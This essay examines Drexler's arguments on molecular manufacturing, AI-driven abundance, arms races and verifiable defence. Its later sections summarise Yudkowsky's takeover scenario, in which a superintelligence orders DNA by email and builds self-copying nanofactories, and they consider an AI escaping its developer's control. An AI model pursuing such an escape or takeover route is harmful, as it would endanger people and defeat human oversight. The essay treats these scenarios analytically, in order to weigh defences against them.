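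The probability that advanced AI will lead to APM within 15 years is the product of several uncertain probabilities. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that engineers could ever build the stiff, fast machinery of *Nanosystems*. If they could, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it would be cheap and reliable enough to matter, and then a 40 per cent chance that advanced AI would get them there within 15 years. The overall chance is 10 per cent. Even if AI were so good that the last figure rose to 100 per cent, the overall chance would be only 25 per cent, because no amount of intelligence can build something that physics rules out. A person can therefore expect very powerful AI soon and still doubt that APM will follow.

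A sudden surprise seems unlikely at present. The people GiveWell interviewed thought that anyone watching the field closely would almost certainly see dangerous capabilities coming, unless a government developed them in secret. They said this in 2015, though, and AI could shorten the warning time by speeding up the later generations.

### Drexler's record with dates

Drexler's own forecasts have been much too early. In a 1993 *Wired* prediction, now in a collection at Elon University, he expected "remarkable results around 2015", with devices of molecular size and a million of that era's supercomputers fitting in a pocket. Nothing like this had happened by 2015.

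*A Double Feature on the Extropians* (Maxwell Tabarrok, 2023) reviews another set of forecasts, made in 1995 by seven members of the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists. The seven, including Drexler, estimated when humanity would achieve such things as indefinite lifespans and machines that reproduce by consuming asteroids. Drexler's forecasts were the worst of the seven. He expected that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, uploaded minds and a way to revive people frozen after death. That year is nearly over, and none of this has happened.

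These forecasts are good evidence that Drexler underestimates how long things take, but much weaker evidence about whether APM is possible.

His 2015 estimate of a decade is different because it was conditional. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told GiveWell that it depended on substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition held. The US government's 2015 budget gave more than $1.5 billion to nanotechnology, but GiveWell found no focused effort to develop APM. The lack of a nanofactory therefore neither refutes nor supports the estimate. But Drexler has often been too optimistic, so his conditions probably left out some obstacles.

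The argument about AI is easier to test, because the progress it mainly depends on is happening whether or not anyone funds APM. Protein design has already improved greatly, and AI systems are doing a growing share of research. If this continues for ten years and well-funded engineers try and fail to build a molecular printer, Drexler will no longer be able to say that design was the bottleneck.

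## What Drexler thinks follows for abundance, conflict and security

Drexler expects AI to enormously expand what people can produce, with or without APM. He thinks this would give rival states much less reason to fight over resources, but would also let them build weapons faster. Much of his recent writing is about how they could reach that abundance without first fighting a catastrophic war.

### Why greed would pay less

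Drexler presented the argument about resources in a 2018 talk in London at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and returned to it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2024). Drexler's coinage "Paretotopian" draws on economics, where a change is Pareto-preferred if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian outcome makes nearly everyone much better off than today.

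If two rivals divide a fixed stock of resources, whatever one gains the other loses. Modest growth doesn't help much. Suppose each side starts with half, the total grows by 50 per cent, and one side takes 90 per cent of the new total. The other is left with less than a third of what it had before, so it has a strong reason to fight. If the total grows a thousandfold, a side that gets only 10 per cent still has 200 times as much as it started with.

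Drexler assumes that utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to it. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. This assumption makes it easy to calculate how much risk a greedy party should accept, though Drexler doesn't do the calculation himself.

As an illustration, suppose each of two rivals holds half of today's resources and the total is about to grow by a factor of G. One side can agree to an equal split, or it can try to take 90 per cent. If the attempt fails, the expansion never happens and the side keeps what it has now. Measured from today, an equal split is worth ln G and a successful grab is worth ln(1.8G), because 90 is 1.8 times 50. The grab is worth trying only if its chance of failure is below

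p = ln 1.8 / ln(1.8G).

| Growth in total resources | Highest risk of failure worth accepting | Holdings of a side left with 10%, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 59% | 0.3 times |
| 2-fold | 46% | 0.4 times |
| 10-fold | 20% | 2 times |
| 100-fold | 11% | 20 times |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 200 times |

The extra utility from taking 90 per cent is the same in every row, but a failed attempt loses more as the expansion gets larger. Much of the change comes early, with a tenfold expansion already bringing the acceptable risk down to 20 per cent. This supports Drexler's view that his strategic case does not depend on nanofactories.

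If failure led to a war that destroyed nine-tenths of the greedy side's present resources, the acceptable risk would fall to about 6 per cent for a thousandfold expansion and 16 per cent for a doubling.

Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that the argument works only if the parties treat the whole expansion as one decision. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and a government that thought only about the next one would be back near the 46 per cent figure and would often find the grab worth trying. At 3.5 per cent growth a year, which Drexler gives as typical for the world economy, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, and no government plans that far ahead. For the argument to apply, AI would have to make the expansion much faster, and leaders would have to expect it.

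### What would stay scarce

The economist Robin Hanson (2013), who greatly admires *Nanosystems*, criticised the social predictions of *Radical Abundance* in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He thought Drexler was wrong to expect people to feel they had enough. In his view, nations with less energy, fewer raw materials or worse designs would still be poor by comparison and would struggle to catch up. Income per person might also fall back as the population grew.

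The point about "enough" does little to weaken the 2024 argument, because a party with logarithmic utility always wants more. Relative poverty is a bigger problem for the argument, since some of what people compete for can't grow. Suppose a side gives equal weight to goods that grow a thousandfold and to fixed things such as territory, and that a successful grab would win it 90 per cent of both. The risk it would accept rises from 8 to 15 per cent. If fixed things have nine-tenths of the weight, it rises to 46 per cent, the same as if everything had only doubled.

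Drexler thinks everyone could keep their place in the status ranking while becoming much richer. In his example from the 2018 talk, billionaires build starships and the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft". This would suit the people at the top, but not anyone who wants to change places with them. Drexler concedes that a desire for power over others "remains problematic". He also said in the talk that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd. That is plausible for conflict over fish and gas, but less so for conflict over military position or national pride. Drexler (2025) admits in a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation* that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

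Hanson's objection about speed may be more damaging. He thought Drexler had given no reason to expect a sudden change, and with a gradual change, leaders would never face the single large decision that Drexler's argument depends on. Drexler's later work on AI offers a reason, but it is only as strong as his case that AI can overcome the delays of slow experiments.

Under abundance, states would still have to worry about what their neighbours might do with their new wealth. Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

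### Weapons at the speed of software

Fast production could make the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look threatening to others and provoke an arms race, much worse. In its 2015 investigation of APM, Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology would probably make new weapons much easier to develop, and would let people produce them quickly and cheaply from a very small industrial base. Designers could test a prototype as soon as a factory had built it. The investigators were especially concerned about new kinds of drones and about centrifuges for enriching uranium.

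A small lead could become large. If factories doubled every hour, as in the faster example from *Nanosystems*, a state with a ten-hour head start could have about a thousand times as much machinery as its rival. Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that one nation might use force to stop another from getting advanced APM. Hanson replied to this kind of worry that a technology that works fast need not be developed quickly. Jets can cross the world in hours, but this did not mean that the first country with any industry could conquer the world.

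Small groups might also use nanofactories to mass-produce weapons. Drexler suggested designing the factories to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This might work for factories that companies sell to the public, but a government could build its own without the restriction. Drexler and Phoenix both expected dangers like these to arise well before anyone could make grey goo, although Phoenix thought someone would probably try to make it eventually.

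AI could cause the same problem, more slowly, through ordinary robots and factories. States would still have more new weapons to worry about and less time to respond to each.

### Why racing is a bad bet

Drexler (2025) argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can be confident of winning. Governments don't know how fast AI will advance, what their rivals have built or stolen, or how new weapons will perform in a real war. As an example, he cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023.

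Certainty could be even more dangerous, because a nuclear state that became sure it was losing might attack before its rival finished. Drexler mentions a possible nuclear explosion high above the sea, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that the other side would respond with a similar strike and not escalate further.

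But uncertainty can also make governments race harder, because a state that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst. Drexler makes a good case that racing is dangerous, but it doesn't follow that one state would be safe if it stopped alone.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler gives each side 95 points if both cooperate. If only one side seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, either could win or lose. He thinks that informed, rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other. Without that confidence, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which seeking domination is the better choice whatever the rival does, because 100 points is better than 95 and a chance of winning is better than certain defeat.

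However, cheating a cooperative rival gains only five points more than cooperating. If a cheat who is caught ends up in an open race worth zero on average, cheating is worse than cooperating once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in twenty. Even mediocre inspection could therefore do a lot to deter cheating, provided the victim found out early enough to respond.

### Defence that others can check

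Drexler wants states to aim for defensive stability, where defences are visibly strong enough that attacking is not worthwhile. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) argues that AI would let states design defensive systems quickly and deploy them in huge numbers. He rejects the usual question of whether a technology favours attack or defence, because it assumes that both sides deploy on a similar scale. Even if an interceptor cost ten times as much as the missile it was meant to stop, states with enough production could agree to build far more interceptors than missiles.

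Drexler takes the theory from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Mass production would help give defence the advantage. For telling the weapons apart, Drexler relies on what he calls structured transparency, negotiated arrangements that reveal some facts and protect others.

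*Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) describes several inspection tools. An inspection system could limit how many questions each side may ask, block questions on certain subjects, or release information only after a delay. An AI system could search a rival's raw data inside a secure facility and report only evidence of a violation. Opening the most sensitive records could require several parties to use their keys together. Cruder precedents date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of missile sites and let each other look into their silos by satellite.

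Governments could use similar arrangements at home to look for terrorist plots without reading everyone's messages. Drexler accepts that larger systems would be more complex, have more ways to fail, and have to earn the trust of people with good reason to be suspicious.

General-purpose factories would make verification harder. A plant that makes interceptors this week might make missiles next week, so inspectors who counted a state's weapons would learn little about what it could have a month later. They would need access to factories and perhaps to design software, the things states most want to keep secret.

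### Changing course late

Drexler wants analysts to prepare plans for a "late pivot", in which states turn from competition to joint defence once the risks become too obvious to ignore. He doesn't ask governments to stop competing now, which he considers unrealistic. Experts from rival countries would develop the proposals in informal talks, and leaders could adopt them in an emergency without having commissioned them. Arms makers would have little reason to object, since they would get the contracts for the defensive systems.

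A state that saw the benefits first could press its rival to follow, which Drexler calls coercive cooperation. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, while a warning describes what will happen anyway, such as the growing danger of an uncontrolled race. But he adds that if the rival understood the offer and still refused, this would suggest hostile intent, and more military preparation would be a natural response. That could go badly wrong, because the rival might understand the offer but doubt that the "defensive" systems were defensive.

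*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic essay on his recent work, calls his approach "strategic judo" because he tries to change the situation so that powerful people's own interests push them toward good outcomes. The essay also lists what is missing, including how a world of such vast capability might go badly wrong and which concrete actions would help. Drexler's four-stage scenario for the pivot doesn't fill the gap, because he doesn't explain how "urgency overcomes institutional friction" at the decisive stage.

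### Could a superintelligence take over?

All of this assumes that people direct the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, thinks it could use molecular technology to do so. In his best-known example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. They assemble into a simple nanofactory, which builds diamond-like "bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

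Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their reasons in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Algae are already solar-powered factories, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that can double in number in less than a day. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They argue that evolution used such weak material because small random changes to a protein often produce something that still works, whereas an intelligent designer could plan several changes at once and use stronger materials. They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and don't expect experiments to delay it much.

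At that speed, the AI could do almost 200 years of thinking while waiting a week for cells to grow, so it might need far fewer experiments. The beaker scenario also includes the step from proteins to diamond-like solids, which is the most doubtful part of Drexler's own route. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that cells use proteins to build bone, but bone, like seashell, isn't atomically precise. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical examination of the scenario, drew on advice from Philip Moriarty about the experimental side. The danger doesn't depend on diamond machinery, though, because an AI that wanted to kill people could try an engineered disease instead.

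Drexler's reply, in his 2019 report, doesn't depend on what APM can do. He takes issue with the "superpowers" that philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability in some area substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that only has to be enormous by today's standards. An AI that could design weapons far beyond ours would have a supercapability, but it would have a superpower only if nobody else could design comparable defences.

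He therefore proposes a "well-prepared world". Before any dangerous agent exists, AI systems would compete as attackers and defenders in simulations that deliberately favour the attackers. Governments would build the defences that won, with a wide margin of safety, and then watch for anyone gathering the physical means to overcome them. The AI systems wouldn't all have to be trustworthy, because others would check their designs. Drexler calls this an "abstract sketch" and leaves open who would run the defences and under what law.

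### Would the defences be ready?

The distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers is sound, but it doesn't rule out a monopoly. Drexler writes in the same report that automating AI research could open a large gap between the leader and its nearest competitor. A state or company could get so far ahead that its supercapabilities became superpowers, and an AI system that escaped its control might then have no equal.

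He also describes the preparation as "unopposed". A rogue AI that doesn't exist yet can't oppose it, but rival states would have reason to obstruct or copy each other's defences. Their rivalry could delay the systems that would protect them both from such an AI.

Drexler's own forecast makes the timing look worse. In the last footnote of *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he predicts that AI will deliver provably secure software first, followed by structured transparency, enormous productive capacity, and the rapid design and deployment of new systems. He puts overwhelming defences last because they depend on all the others. An attacker could skip several of these steps, because nobody has to verify a weapon or agree to it, and a weapon that copies itself doesn't need a large factory.

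States could therefore face a dangerous period when they could mass-produce new weapons but had not yet built the defences. This period would be longer if the pivot came late and shorter if states had good plans. Drexler thinks that in a fast scenario states could change their forces within months. That might be quick enough against ordinary factories, but not against a factory that doubled every hour.

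A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay about how to read Drexler objected that his long-range predictions had gone too badly for anyone to trust the new ones. The essay's author replied that he was recommending Drexler's arguments to stimulate thought and wasn't asking anyone to defer to them. Drexler avoids dates in his strategic essays, but he still forecasts the order in which capabilities will arrive, and his plan fails if dangerous weapons come early.

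Drexler's broadest claim about defence is that AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". He calls this a truism, and it depends mostly on the condition "properly positioned". His example of an engineered pandemic is more useful than the general claim. Even if nobody could stop the pandemic once it had begun, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. This monitoring could begin long before defences were mass-produced. It would also guard against the first step of Yudkowsky's scenario, where the AI orders its DNA by email, as long as the monitors could recognise what the sequences were for.
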